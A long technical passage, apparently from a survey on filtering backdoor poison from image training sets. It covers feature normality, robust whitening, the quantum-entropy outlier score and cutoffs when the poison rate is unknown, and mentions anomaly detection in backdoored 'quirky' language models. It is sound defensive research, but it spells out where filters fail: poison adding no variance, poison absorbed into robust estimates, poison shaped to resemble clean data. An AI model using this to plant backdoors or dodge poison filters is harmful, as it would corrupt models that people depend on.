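Differences in the length of feature vectors are harder to average away. Suppose the deviations of clean images from their mean are Gaussian, except that the network multiplies half of them by 0.5 and the other half by 1.5. The kurtosis is then 4.9 in every direction. The squared length departs further from Gaussian behavior because the multiplier affects all dimensions at once. The quadratic function that measures it has an average square of 8 in 20 dimensions and 22 in 64 dimensions, compared with 1 for a Gaussian. These heavy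 tails therefore cause more trouble as the defender keeps more dimensions.

The best measurements come from research on out-of-distribution detection, which tries to spot inputs unlike the training data, often by their Mahalanobis distance from each class. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested 44 networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs. In one of them, SwinV2-B, the lengths of the feature vectors varied far more within and between classes than a Gaussian model predicts. After they subtracted the class means, the features still had much heavier tails than a Gaussian in the three directions they plotted.

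Those plots combine a thousand classes, and mixing classes with different variances produces heavy tails even if each class is Gaussian. For a filter that handles one class at a time, the variation in length within each class is better evidence.

Dividing each feature vector by its length brought the tails closer to Gaussian and made the classes' covariances more alike, which would also help a defender who pools them. It improved detection of unfamiliar images in 41 of the 44 networks. With the cutoff set to accept 95% of familiar images, the share of unfamiliar images that passed as familiar fell from 42.5% to 34.9% on average. For SwinV2-B on one carefully cleaned test set, it fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. Two of the three exceptions were vision transformers trained with a particular mix of augmentation and regularisation, and their features were already close to Gaussian.

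Before normalisation, images with short feature vectors got low outlier scores whether they were familiar or not. A poison filter could likewise discard clean deer images with long feature vectors and keep truck images with short ones. However, normalising erases any poison signal that lies only in the length. The experiments also used clean training data, so they show that normalisation improves the Gaussian fit, but not that it improves poison removal.

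Scaling vectors to unit length is not always best. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) divided each vector by a power of its length and found that the best power depended on the network and the data. They could choose the power without seeing any outliers, based on how quickly the within-class variances fall off and how many directions the data occupies locally. In some networks, most of the useful signal was in the low-variance directions, where whitening magnifies errors as well as poison.

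### When means and covariances are enough

An older theoretical result suggests the exact shape of the distribution may not matter. *Random Matrix Theory Proves that Deep Learning Representations of GAN-data Behave as Gaussian Mixtures* (Seddik, Louart and colleagues, 2020) studies images from generative adversarial networks, which turn Gaussian noise into pictures. Each layer of the generator and of the network that computes the features can stretch distances by only a limited factor. If the combined factor stays bounded, any measurement that changes gradually with the features stays close to its average.

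From this they proved that, as the numbers of images and features grow together, the matrix of inner products between feature vectors behaves like that of a Gaussian mixture with the same means and covariances. In their simulations, features from real ImageNet photographs also behaved this way.

The result covers the eigenvalues and leading eigenvectors that the spectral-signature filter uses, but not the fourth moments that the covariance filter needs. For example, applying ReLU to a single Gaussian variable meets the theorem's conditions, but the output has a kurtosis of 5.4, compared with 3 for a Gaussian.

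Later work has found limits to the equivalence even for simpler tasks. *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* (Mai and Liao, 2024) analyses linear classifiers on data built from independent factors. A classifier performs as it would on Gaussian data if the factors that carry information about the class are Gaussian within each class. Otherwise, its performance can depend on more than means and covariances. The paper also reviews results showing that a random multiplier on each data point, like the varying lengths above, breaks the equivalence. A poison filter may face a similar problem, because it depends on the few directions that separate the poison from the clean data, where an approximation that holds on average may fail.

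### Collapse late in training

Papyan, Han and Donoho discovered in 2020 that features in the penultimate layer shrink towards their class means if training continues after the network classifies every training image correctly (reviewed in *Neural Collapse*, 2022).

If the features shrank equally in all directions, it would do no harm, because the Mahalanobis separation ρ does not depend on scale. If they shrink unevenly, some directions can end up with almost no variance, so whitening divides by numbers close to zero and magnifies noise. If they collapsed completely, trucks labelled "deer" would also end up at the same point as the real deer.

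Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) found in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* that the collapse is incomplete. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five, one of which contained both deer and trucks, and trained a network on the merged labels. The features formed five tight clusters, each with two visible sub-clusters that remained after 1,000 passes through the data. They then clustered the features within each merged class and trained a linear classifier on the recovered groups, which reached over 93% accuracy on the original ten classes.

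That suggests trucks among deer can remain distinguishable, although the two groups here were equal in size and the clusters were found with a nonlinear method. Early in training the features formed ten clusters, and the merged labels became dominant only later. If the final features look collapsed, a defender could try a copy of the network saved earlier in training. The drawback is that natural groups within a class also remain separate in the earlier copy.

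### A rare group of clean images

Large natural groups do little harm after whitening by the covariance of all clean images, because whitening limits how far a group's mean can be from the class mean. For a group that makes up a share q of the class, the limit is √((1 − q)/q). This is 1 for a group that makes up half the class, but 5.7 for one that makes up 3%.

Suppose 150 of the 5,000 clean deer images, or 3%, show antlers against snow. Their features form a tight clump 6 standard deviations from those of the other deer. An attacker adds 125 truck images, whose features form a tight clump 5 standard deviations away in a perpendicular direction. A robust estimator may treat both clumps as contamination and return the covariance of the remaining 4,850 deer images.

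The usual rule then removes 1.5 × 125, or about 188 images. If the filter ranks images by whitened distance along these two directions, it removes all 150 antlered deer first and then only 38 trucks, leaving 87 trucks in the training set. The truck attack stopped working at about 64 trucks, so the retrained network could keep its backdoor. It could also lose its only examples of antlered deer in snow.

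Whitening by the true clean covariance, which includes the antlered deer, would put those deer only 4.1 units from the mean, so the filter would remove all 125 trucks first. But the estimator can't distinguish the deer from 150 poisoned images with the same features. Antlers can even work as a trigger. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc et al., 2023) cites evidence that adding antlers to other CIFAR-10 images makes a network more likely to classify them as deer.

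One response is to model several clean groups instead of one. *Gaussian Latent Representations for Uncertainty Estimation using Mahalanobis Distance in Deep Classifiers* (2023) splits classes into sub-clusters during training, which more than halved the features' deviation from a Gaussian on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues score an item by its distance from the nearest known group. If a class is poisoned, either method could accept the trucks as another legitimate group unless someone has checked what each group contains.

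Local outlier scores compare how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbours are, so they don't assume that the data forms a single cluster. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) found that these scores work well on CLIP models, which learn from images paired with captions. Poisoning 0.01% of the data is enough to attack these models. The poisoned images lay in much sparser regions than clean ones.

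A cluster of 250 trucks in a deer class may behave differently, since each truck has many others close by. Local scores also don't show which groups are legitimate. Huang and colleagues applied their local scores to a public dataset that nobody had deliberately poisoned and found what they call an unintentional backdoor.

### Features that depend on the poison

Both contamination models assume that the attacker controls a fraction ε of the points and cannot move the rest. That is true of the images but not of their features. Adding trucks to the training set changes the network's weights, which moves the features of all 5,000 clean deer. The clean features also depend on one another, because the network was trained on those same images. The theorems about robust estimation therefore don't strictly apply, even if each class looks perfectly Gaussian.

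A defender could restore some independence by training on half of the data and computing features for the other half. Given the trained network, the clean features in the second half are independent if the original images were. But each half would contain only about 62 of the 125 poisoned trucks, roughly the number at which the attack stops working, so the network may not learn the trigger well enough to separate the trucks. A network trained on other data may also fail to learn the trigger.

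### Checks on real features

A defender can compare the features with whitened Gaussian data. The reference values below are for 5,000 images in 20 dimensions.

| Check | Expected for Gaussian data | What to do if the result is very different |
|---|---|---|
| Projection on one direction, plotted against normal quantiles | About 14 images beyond 3 standard deviations, and usually none beyond 4 | If both tails are long, normalise lengths or keep fewer dimensions; if there is a bump on one side, look at those images |
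| Squared whitened length | Average 20, with about 5 images above 45 | Normalise lengths and repeat |
| Kurtosis in a fixed direction | 3, with a standard error of 0.07 | Plot the direction to see whether it has long tails or a small cluster |
| Ratio of variances estimated from two random halves of the class | Between about 0.78 and 1.29 in every direction | Keep fewer dimensions or pool classes |
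| Images flagged at different layers | Little overlap among falsely flagged images if the layers' errors are unrelated | Inspect images flagged at several layers first; if the lists disagree, do not rely on one layer |

Poison also makes the features non-Gaussian, so a check can fail because of poison or for natural reasons. Comparing the class with the others helps, because the same network produced their features. If all ten CIFAR-10 classes have long tails, the defender should change the features or the estimator. If only the deer class has a bump, the defender should look at the images in it before deleting anything. In the example with 150 antlered deer, the kurtosis along their direction would be about 9, and a plot would show the clump.

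A random projection mixes so many features that it can look normal even when a few directions do not, so failing a normality test on random projections is much more informative than passing one. *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (2022) ran such tests and found that features from Inception, an older image classifier, were not Gaussian, while CLIP's came closer. A defender should also test the principal components that the filter uses and the directions with the highest kurtosis. Since a search will find high kurtosis by chance, the defender should compare the result with the same search on simulated Gaussian data of the same size.

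Formal tests are less useful than plots here. *Training-free Detection of Generated Videos via Spatial-Temporal Likelihoods* (2026) applies the Anderson–Darling test, which gives extra weight to the tails, to each feature separately and accepts normality when the statistic is below 0.752. With 5,000 images, such a test can reject features for departures from normality too small to affect a filter. Tests of all dimensions at once can fail when there are too few samples. *QAEncoder* (2024) reports that the Henze–Zirkler test often rejects truly Gaussian data in 768 dimensions for this reason.

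Agreement between estimates from random halves of the data shows that sampling noise is small, but both estimates can still be wrong because both halves contain the same kind of poison.

### Choosing a layer

Features are commonly taken from the last layer before the output, but those features often fit the assumptions worst. *Igeood* (2022) tested each feature of one network separately within each class. On average, the features were close to normal at every layer except the last one before the output, where the assumption sometimes failed. *Evaluating generative networks using Gaussian mixtures of image features* (2021) found that Inception's final features were not Gaussian and suggested that features taken before the ReLU and averaging steps might be.

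Earlier layers may also separate the poison better if clean and poisoned features merge as they pass through the network. Hayase and colleagues suspect this merging happened with the dogs labelled as cats. On two other pairs of classes, their filter removed none of the poison from the same kind of attack. They used features from the penultimate residual block, so running the filter on an earlier layer would test their explanation. If the layer is too close to the input, though, the network may not yet have amplified the trigger.

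Combining layers avoids having to pick one. *TrustMix* (2026) reports that in deeper networks, averaging the Mahalanobis distance over intermediate blocks detects unfamiliar inputs better than using the last layer alone. A poison filter that did this would need a separate robust estimate at each layer, and averaging could dilute a signal that appears at only one layer.

If a defender uses a single layer, choosing the one with the most extreme outliers is risky because clean data with heavy tails also has them. It is safer to choose a layer where the other classes pass the checks, and then see which images in the suspect class stand out.

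## Scoring points with quantum entropy

After projection and robust whitening, each image in the suspect class is represented by k numbers. The defender must then combine them into a single score that ranks the images by how suspicious they look. Hayase and colleagues adapt the QUE score, which Dong and colleagues designed for outlier detection and robust mean estimation. QUE is a compromise between two simpler scores.

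### Two simple scores and how they fail

Two simple scores use an image's whitened features y, centred at the estimated clean mean. The first is the squared norm divided by the number of dimensions, ‖y‖²/k. The second is the squared projection (v · y)², where v is the direction in which the whitened class, poison included, varies most.

The norm counts every direction equally, so a shift in one direction is hard to detect against the noise in the others. Suppose k = 100 and the poisoned images lie 3 standard deviations from the clean ones along a single direction, with the same unit noise as the clean images. The shift raises the average squared length from 100 to 109. The norm score averages 1.09 for poisoned images and 1 for clean ones, and the clean scores have a standard deviation of 0.14. If 5% of the class is poisoned and the filter removes the top 7.5%, it removes only about a fifth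 of the poisoned images.

Projecting on v does much better here if v points along the shift. Clean images then score 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4, while poisoned ones average 10, and the same cutoff catches about four fifths of the poison. But suppose the poison consists of three equal groups, each shifted by 3 in a direction perpendicular to the other two. If v lines up with one group's shift, the other two groups project onto the centre of the clean images, so the score can't distinguish them.

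### Deriving the score

A natural remedy is to use several directions and give the suspicious ones more weight. Take perpendicular directions v₁, …, v_k with weights p₁, …, p_k that add up to 1, and score each image by the weighted sum of its squared projections. In matrix form the score is

$$\tau = y^\top U y, \qquad U = \sum_{j} p_j\, v_j v_j^\top.$$

U is positive semidefinite, so no score is negative, and its trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) is 1. If Σ̃ is the average of yyᵀ over the class, the average score is tr(UΣ̃), the weighted average of the variances along the chosen directions.

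Maximising that average alone would put all the weight on the top direction. Dong and colleagues therefore add a reward for spreading the weight, and solve

$$\max_{U\succeq 0,\ \mathrm{tr}\,U=1}\ \beta\,\mathrm{tr}(U\tilde\Sigma) + S(U), \qquad S(U) = -\mathrm{tr}(U\log U).$$

S(U) = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ is the entropy of the weights pⱼ. It is zero when one direction has all the weight and largest, at log k, when all k directions have equal weight. The parameter β, which both papers call α, sets how much variance counts relative to entropy.

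The entropy depends only on the weights, so for any given weights the best directions are those that maximise the variance term. These are the eigenvectors of Σ̃, with the largest weights on the largest eigenvalues λⱼ. It remains to choose the weights that maximise

$$\beta\sum_j p_j\lambda_j - \sum_j p_j\log p_j.$$

At the maximum, moving a little weight from one direction to another must change nothing, so the derivative βλⱼ − log pⱼ − 1 has to be the same for every j. Each weight is therefore proportional to exp(βλⱼ), and

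$$U = \frac{\exp(\beta\tilde\Sigma)}{\mathrm{tr}\exp(\beta\tilde\Sigma)}.$$

The exponential of a symmetric matrix has the same eigenvectors as the matrix, and its eigenvalues are the exponentials of the original ones.

The name "quantum entropy" comes from physics, where a positive semidefinite matrix U of trace one describes the state of a quantum system and S(U) is the von Neumann entropy, or quantum entropy, of that state. The method uses this formula but runs on an ordinary computer.

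### The form used for poison

Hayase and colleagues rescale the exponent. Their score is

$$\tau = \frac{y^\top Q_\beta\, y}{\mathrm{tr}\,Q_\beta}, \qquad Q_\beta = \exp\!\left(\frac{\beta(\tilde\Sigma-I)}{\|\tilde\Sigma\|_2-1}\right),$$

where ‖Σ̃‖₂ is the largest eigenvalue. At β = 0, Q is the identity matrix and the score is ‖y‖²/k. As β grows towards infinity, the weight of every direction except the top one vanishes by comparison, which leaves (v · y)². The two simple scores are therefore the ends of the range.

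Dividing by the excess variance of the top direction ensures that this direction always gets e^β times the weight of a direction with variance one, however strong or weak the poison is. At β = 4, the value Hayase and colleagues use throughout, that factor is 54.6. Subtracting I makes no difference by itself, because it multiplies Q and its trace by the same number.

In the example with k = 100 and one shifted direction, suppose the top eigenvalue is much larger than the others, which all equal 1. The top direction gets 54.6/(54.6 + 99), or about 36% of the weight, and the other 99 share the rest. Poisoned images now have an average score of about 4.2, while clean ones average 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.5. If the poison is split into three groups, three directions get about 21% of the weight each, and each group has an average score of about 2.9.

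The table compares the scores by the probability that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one. This probability is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), and random guessing gives 50%.

| Score | Poison in one direction | Poison in three perpendicular directions |
|---|---|---|
| Squared norm (β = 0) | 67% | 67% |
| QUE score with β = 4 | 97% | 93% |
| Top direction alone (β = ∞) | 97% | 66% |

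Real samples are less favourable. With 250 poisoned images among 5,000 clean ones, a shift of 3 raises the variance in its direction to only about 1.43, while sampling error alone raises the largest of the other 99 eigenvalues to about 1.3. Some directions that contain only noise then get up to 11 times the ordinary weight, and the top direction's share of the weight falls from 36% to about 23%.

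The effect of β also depends on k. With 20 dimensions instead of 100, the top direction gets 74% of the weight at β = 4, because the weight is split among fewer directions.

In their outlier experiments, Dong and colleagues divide the exponent by the largest eigenvalue instead of its excess over 1, so β = 4 gives different weights there. With a top eigenvalue of 1.43, the top direction would get only 3.3 times the weight of an ordinary one under their scaling, and about 3% of the total. Their form suits outliers that add a lot of variance, but backdoor poison may add little.

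### How the score does on backdoors

Hayase and colleagues compared five values of β on one-way, two-way and three-way pixel attacks. The table gives the number of poisoned images left after the usual removal of 1.5 times as many images as were added.

| Attack | Poisoned images | β = 0 | β = 2 | β = 4 | β = 8 | β = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-way | 500 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 118 |
| 2-way | 250 | 69 | 40 | 30 | 49 | 97 |
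| 3-way | 62 | 22 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

β = 4 is the best choice in every row, or ties for best. The advantage over β = 2 and β = 8 is less certain, because these are single runs. In the main results of the same paper, the filter with β = 4 left 13 poisoned images from a 2-way attack of this size, not 30. The failures at the two ends are too large to dismiss in this way.

The single direction did worst against one trigger and best against three, the reverse of what one might expect. With 500 images and one trigger, the poisoned features varied widely in many directions. The clean and poisoned images overlapped along the top direction, which was 35.7 degrees away from the line between their means. The norm worked well because the poisoned images were far out in many directions. In the 3-way attack with 62 images, the poison varied strongly in one direction and little in the others, so the norm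 diluted the only useful signal.

The number of triggers therefore doesn't reliably indicate how many directions the poison occupies in the features. A defender doesn't know either number in advance, which is the best argument for an intermediate β. Hayase and colleagues also use the average QUE score to choose k and identify the target class.

### Tests on other kinds of outlier

Dong and colleagues tested their version on three kinds of data with known outliers:

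- **Synthetic data.** The clean points are Gaussian in 128 dimensions. The outliers form tight clumps on both sides of the centre along several perpendicular directions.
- **Word embeddings.** The clean points are 100-dimensional vectors for the words in a section of a Sherlock Holmes novel. The outliers come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles.
- **Images with dead pixels.** The clean points are about 4,500 CIFAR-10 images, reduced to their red channel. In about 500 others, split into groups, one pixel per group has a fixed value.

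The baselines were the two simple scores, two methods based on distances to nearest neighbours, and two standard detectors from a software library, isolation forest and elliptic envelope. On all three datasets, the QUE score beat both simple scores by more than one standard deviation across 20 trials, for a wide range of β. On the synthetic data, its lead over the single-direction score grew with the number of outlier directions. The best β fell as that number rose, because the weight has to cover more directions. A β of 4 was a good default.

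The other methods can fail on the synthetic data. With 20% outliers in 10 directions, each outlier lies about 7 units from the centre, while a typical clean point lies about 11, so the norm ranks the outliers as the most normal points. Neighbour distances are also misleading, because every outlier is close to others in its clump.

These experiments were easier than backdoor filtering in one respect. The whitening for the real data was computed from a separate clean sample, such as another section of the novel, and a defender against poisoning usually doesn't have a clean sample.

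The ranking reversed on a dataset of internet advertisements with 10% outliers and no whitening. The QUE score had an AUC of 0.626, compared with 0.539 for the single direction, 0.723 for the norm and 0.855 for the nearest-neighbour method. The outliers were isolated points that a method could recognise individually, so looking for a shared direction was the wrong approach.

The score has also worked on language models, though unevenly. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when certain names appeared in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule when other names did. They then tried to detect from the models' activations which rule was in use. On Mistral 7B, a modified QUE score had an average AUC of 0.936, against 0.828 for a method that compares two fitted Gaussians. On Llama 3.1 8B, its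 average AUC was only 0.791. In follow-up work, EleutherAI, the group behind the study, again found it somewhat better than other methods on the Llama model but poor on tasks other than arithmetic.

The score could use the unlabelled suspect data, as in a poison filter, but Johnston and colleagues had trusted examples for the whitening, and the anomalies were not rare. Both conditions make detection easier than it is when filtering a training set.

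### Faster mean estimation

Dong and colleagues also used the score to speed up robust mean estimation, because the basic filter can need up to d rounds. Reducing the variance in many directions at once takes fewer rounds, but the algorithm must prevent the attacker from exploiting its switches between directions.

The algorithm starts with equal weights on all points. Write M₀ for their covariance and M_t for the covariance after t rounds of reweighting. Each round has three steps:

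1. Add up all the covariance matrices so far, divide by the largest eigenvalue of M₀, and take the matrix exponential, scaled to trace one. Call the result U_t.
2. Score every point by its squared deviation from the current mean, weighted by U_t.
3. If the average score exceeds a third of the largest eigenvalue of M₀, reduce the weights of high-scoring points until the average has fallen to a third of its value or less.

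As in the basic filter, step 3 takes more weight from bad points than from good ones. The same argument applies because the average score of the clean points is about 1 or less for any U_t, apart from a small correction for the shifted mean.

Adding up the past matrices in step 1 gives more weight to directions where the variance has stayed high over many rounds. This is the matrix multiplicative weights method, a standard tool in optimisation. Its general error bound implies that after T rounds

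$$\|M_T\|_2 \le \left(\frac{2}{3}+\frac{\log d}{T}\right)\|M_0\|_2.$$

With T = 20 log d, the largest variance falls by at least a quarter. The algorithm then restarts from the new weights and repeats until no direction has much excess variance.

For 4,096 features, 20 log d is about 166 rounds. With these constants, reducing the largest variance from 10,000 to 100 could take more than 2,000 rounds, compared with up to 4,096 for the basic filter. The proved advantage is modest at this size, though it grows quickly with d. The constants are also loose in that the argument stops working once the largest variance is below 100, when 5% of the points could still shift the mean by about 2.3 units.

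A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Dong and colleagues asked for measured running times and a comparison with slower but stronger estimators. The published experiments test the outlier score, so they don't show how much time the full mean estimator saves in practice.

### Making the score cheap to compute

Computing the score directly requires forming a d × d covariance matrix and taking its exponential. With 5,250 images and 4,096 features, forming the matrix alone takes about 88 billion multiplications. Dong and colleagues avoid this with two approximations.

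The score of a point is proportional to the squared length of exp(βΣ̃/2)y, up to the scaling of β. They replace the exponential with a polynomial in Σ̃, whose degree need only grow with log d. Applying a polynomial to a vector takes only repeated multiplication by Σ̃, and

$$\tilde\Sigma u = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,(y_i\cdot u)$$

can be computed from the data without forming Σ̃. One such multiplication takes about 2nd operations, or 43 million here.

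Doing this separately for every image would still be slow, so the second approximation uses a sketch, a random matrix with on the order of log n rows. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma shows that multiplying vectors by such a matrix nearly preserves their lengths. The algorithm applies the polynomial once to each row of the sketch, and can then score each image with a few inner products. The proof allows a 10% error in each score, which matters little when the average score is 4.2 for poisoned images and 1 for clean ones.

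The approximate scores still beat both simple scores on synthetic data with 8,192 dimensions. A filter that first projects the data to 100 dimensions or fewer does not need the approximation, because computing the exact exponential of a 100 × 100 matrix takes a fraction of a second.

### Poison that adds no variance

The score gives weight to directions with excess variance, so it misses poison that doesn't add variance. Another reviewer of the paper by Dong and colleagues asked what would happen if all the outliers were exactly at the true mean. The outliers' squared projections would be zero in every direction, so their scores would be zero at any β. If they made up 5% of the class, the variance would fall to 0.95 in every direction, and a filter that cuts the highest scores would remove only clean images.

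A small shift has almost the same effect, because the variance it adds is too small to distinguish from sampling error. The score also fails to detect poison that the robust estimator has included in its estimate of the clean data, because whitening then masks it.

The normalised form does not show when this has happened, because it gives the top direction e^β times the ordinary weight whether the excess variance there is 0.4 or 0.01. Scoring a class with no poison therefore still ranks some clean images at the top.

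## Setting the cutoff when the poison rate and target class are unknown

A score only ranks the images, so the defender still has to decide how many to remove and from which class. The standard rule removes 1.5εn images from the target class, where εn is the number of poisoned images, but a defender usually knows neither εn nor the target class.

### The cost of a wrong guess

The table assumes that a class holds 5,000 clean images and 250 poisoned ones, and that the score ranks every poisoned image above every clean one. A worse ranking can only increase the values in the last two columns.

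| Assumed number of poisoned images | Images removed | Poisoned images left | Clean images lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 | 100 | 0 |
| 250 | 375 | 0 | 125 |
| 500 | 750 | 0 | 500 |

The factor of 1.5 compensates for underestimating the number of poisoned images by up to a third. If 250 images are poisoned, an estimate of at least 167 means that at least 250 are removed.

Guessing too low is usually worse than guessing too high. The truck attack succeeded 33% of the time with 62 poisoned images and 63% of the time with 125, so 100 leftover images could keep the backdoor working about half the time. Guessing 500 discards a tenth of the clean images. These are the most unusual ones, like the antlered deer in the earlier example, so the network may get worse at recognizing rare kinds of deer even if its overall accuracy hardly changes.

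Hayase and colleagues varied the number of images removed in three pixel attacks with 125 to 500 poisoned images. The share of poison removed barely changed as they went from removing as many images as were poisoned to removing twice that number. In these attacks, a guess at the poison rate that was up to a third too low or too high would have made little difference to the poison removed.

That test varied the cutoff, but the filter also uses the assumed rate in two earlier steps, one of which is the automatic choice of k, the number of dimensions. In the cigar example for that rule, the largest variance was about 2.5 after a successful filter and 1.5 after a failed one. With an assumed rate of 2%, those figures fall to about 1.4 and 1.2, because much of the clump stays in the data even when the filter finds it. The rule still picks the right k, but the margin is small enough that sampling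 noise could reverse the choice.

The assumed poison rate also affects the robust estimate, where guessing too high or too low can do harm. In Hayase and colleagues' version of the covariance filter, a higher assumed rate loosens the stopping rule, so the filter may stop while poison still distorts the estimate. In versions that tune the cutoff to remove a set fraction of the points, a low guess can leave poison in.

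*Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) tested mean estimators on data with 20% corruption, using assumed rates from 1% to 46%. Most estimators, including a QUE filter, performed almost identically across that range. With a low assumed rate, the QUE filter removes fewer points per round but runs for more rounds. One method got worse when the assumed rate was too low.

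There is less evidence for complete poison filters. Wang et al. and Yang et al. also gave SPECTRE the true amount of poison when they tested it.

A generous cutoff can't make up for a score that fails to separate poisoned data from clean data. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) applied the spectral-signature filter to classes with 100 poisoned images each and flagged 135 images per class. For most pairs of classes, none of the flagged images was poisoned.

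### Good estimates without knowing ε

Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, showed how to convert an estimator that needs an upper bound on the poison rate into one that doesn't. Suppose the estimator guarantees an error of at most f(a) whenever the assumed rate a is at least the true rate, and guarantees nothing otherwise. The conversion has three steps:

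1. Run the estimator with a series of assumed rates, such as 40%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 2.5%.
2. Compare the results in pairs. If two assumed rates a and b are both high enough, each result is close to the truth, so the two results are at most f(a) + f(b) apart.
3. Return the result for the smallest assumed rate that passes this test against every larger one.

The error of the chosen result is at most 3f(a*), where a* is the smallest rate in the series that is at least the true rate. The rate a* passes every comparison, so the chosen rate is at most a*. The chosen result is therefore within 2f(a*) of the result for a*, which is within f(a*) of the truth. This bound is three times the guarantee for someone who knew which rate to use. A variant that may take more computation reduces the factor to 2, and Jain and colleagues prove that no rule of this kind can do better.

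The chosen rate is not an estimate of ε, though. Suppose the true rate is 4.8%, the true mean is 0 and f(a) = √a. Every run with an assumed rate of 5% or more returns 0.1.

- If the 2.5% run returns 0.6, it is 0.5 away from the 5% result. The limit is 0.22 + 0.16 = 0.38, so the method rejects it and returns 0.1.
- If the 2.5% run returns 0.3, it passes. The method returns 0.3, well within the guaranteed error of 0.67, but the chosen rate is only about half the true one.

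As with the mean filter, poison that hardly moves the estimate can stay in the training data and still plant a backdoor. Even a perfect estimate of the clean mean and covariance would give only each image's distance from the centre, which is not enough to tell a poisoned image from a clean but unusual one.

The problem is harder when the covariance is also unknown. The conversion still works for Gaussian data, because the defender can compute the total variation distance between two estimated Gaussians without knowing the true one. For general distributions, Jain and colleagues give a counterexample like the earlier dataset with most points at zero and the rest at 4.6. If the points at 4.6 are poisoned, the clean data has no variance, and if they are clean, the poison rate ε is zero. An error that scales with both the clean standard deviation and ε would therefore be zero in both cases. No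 estimator can achieve this, because the data is identical in the two cases but the clean means differ. Filtering network features poses a similar problem, since the features are not quite Gaussian.

Later work shows that a defender who doesn't know ε also can't tell how accurate the estimate is. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (2024) proves that a confidence interval for a Gaussian mean has to be exponentially wider if it must be valid for any ε. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, extended this to d features. If ε is known, the width is of order √(d/n) + ε. If the defender knows only that ε is at most 5%, the best possible width is of order

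$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\log(n/d)}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}.$$

The first term remains even when the data is clean, because a sample that looks perfectly Gaussian could be a contaminated sample from a Gaussian with a different mean. A defender who knows that ε is zero can halve the width with four times as many images. A defender who doesn't know this would have to raise the number of images per dimension from 250 to 250⁴, about 4 billion.

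Wang, Chai and Gao (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model*, found that not knowing the poison rate widens confidence intervals even when poisoned points differ from clean ones only by a shift and all points have the same Gaussian noise. If the noise variance is also unknown, halving the interval's width takes at least 256 times as much data.

### Estimating the poison rate itself

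With a sample of trusted clean images, a defender can estimate a lower bound on ε. Let f be the density of the whole class in feature space, h the density of the clean images and g that of the poisoned ones, so that f = (1 − ε)h + εg. Since g can't be negative, f is at least (1 − ε)h everywhere, and so

$$\varepsilon \ge 1-\min_x\frac{f(x)}{h(x)}.$$

If the share of a class's images in some region of feature space is only 96% of the share in the clean sample, at least 4% of the class is poisoned.

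This is a case of mixture proportion estimation, which estimates the share of a known component in a mixture. The bound is exact if clean images occur somewhere that poisoned ones practically never do, a condition called irreducibility. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted et al., 2023) points out that almost all methods assume it. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) notes that it holds for two Gaussians with different means if the known one has at least as much variance, so a tight clump of trucks would satisfy it. But an attacker can violate it by making some of the poison resemble clean data. If a quarter of the poison has the same feature distribution as the clean images, a poison rate of 5% looks like 3.75%.

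The data can't provide an upper bound on the poison rate. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) shows that any part of the known component can be moved into the unknown one without changing the mixture, so in principle any number of the ordinary-looking deer images could come from the attacker.

Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by using outside knowledge of the clean share in one region. If people inspect the images there and find that 98.7% are clean, and f/h in that region is 0.9625, then the clean share of the whole class is 0.987 × 0.9625 ≈ 95%. This only works if the inspectors can recognise the poison, which is hard in a clean-label attack.

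Even the lower bound requires many trusted images. In a region that holds half of the clean distribution, 30 trusted images give the expected count with an error of about 18%, which is far too large to detect a 5% shortfall. Reducing the error to 2.5% takes about 1,600 trusted images from the same class.

### Three practical cutoffs

The defender can sometimes get an upper bound on the amount of poison from where the data came from. An untrusted contributor who supplied 1% of CIFAR-10 supplied 500 images. All 500 could carry the same label, so the bound for every class is 500 images, even though 1% of a class is only 50. Wang and colleagues set their cutoff to remove 1.5 times the largest amount of poison they expect, which in this example would be 750 images from a class.

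A second option is to sort the scores and cut where they drop sharply. This works when the poison is far from the clean data. Suppose both groups have unit noise and their means are 5 standard deviations apart along the direction used for scoring. With 5,000 clean and 250 poisoned images, a histogram has a clear valley about 3 standard deviations from the clean mean, and a cut there misses about six poisoned images and discards about seven clean ones. If the means are only 3 standard deviations apart, there is no valley, and the counts fall steadily from the clean centre outwards. An unpoisoned class also has a largest gap between consecutive scores, often near the top, so a rule that cuts at the largest gap will remove clean images from it.

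Trusted clean images can also set the cutoff directly. Yang and colleagues score each of their 30 per class after leaving it out of the set used to approximate it. If the m trusted images have mean score $\bar{s}$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma$, the cutoff is

$$\bar{s}+t\,\hat\sigma\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{m}},$$

where t is the 99th percentile of Student's t-distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. This distribution allows for error in estimating the mean and standard deviation from so few images. With 30 trusted images, the cutoff is 2.5 standard deviations above their mean, and with five it is 4.1. The rule doesn't use ε, so the number of images removed depends on the data.

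If the trusted and inspected scores had the same Gaussian distribution, about 1% of clean images would exceed the cutoff. In 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, the method flagged an average of 1.96% of all clean training images, or about 950. If all of these came from the target class, the method flagged nearly a fifth of that class's clean images.

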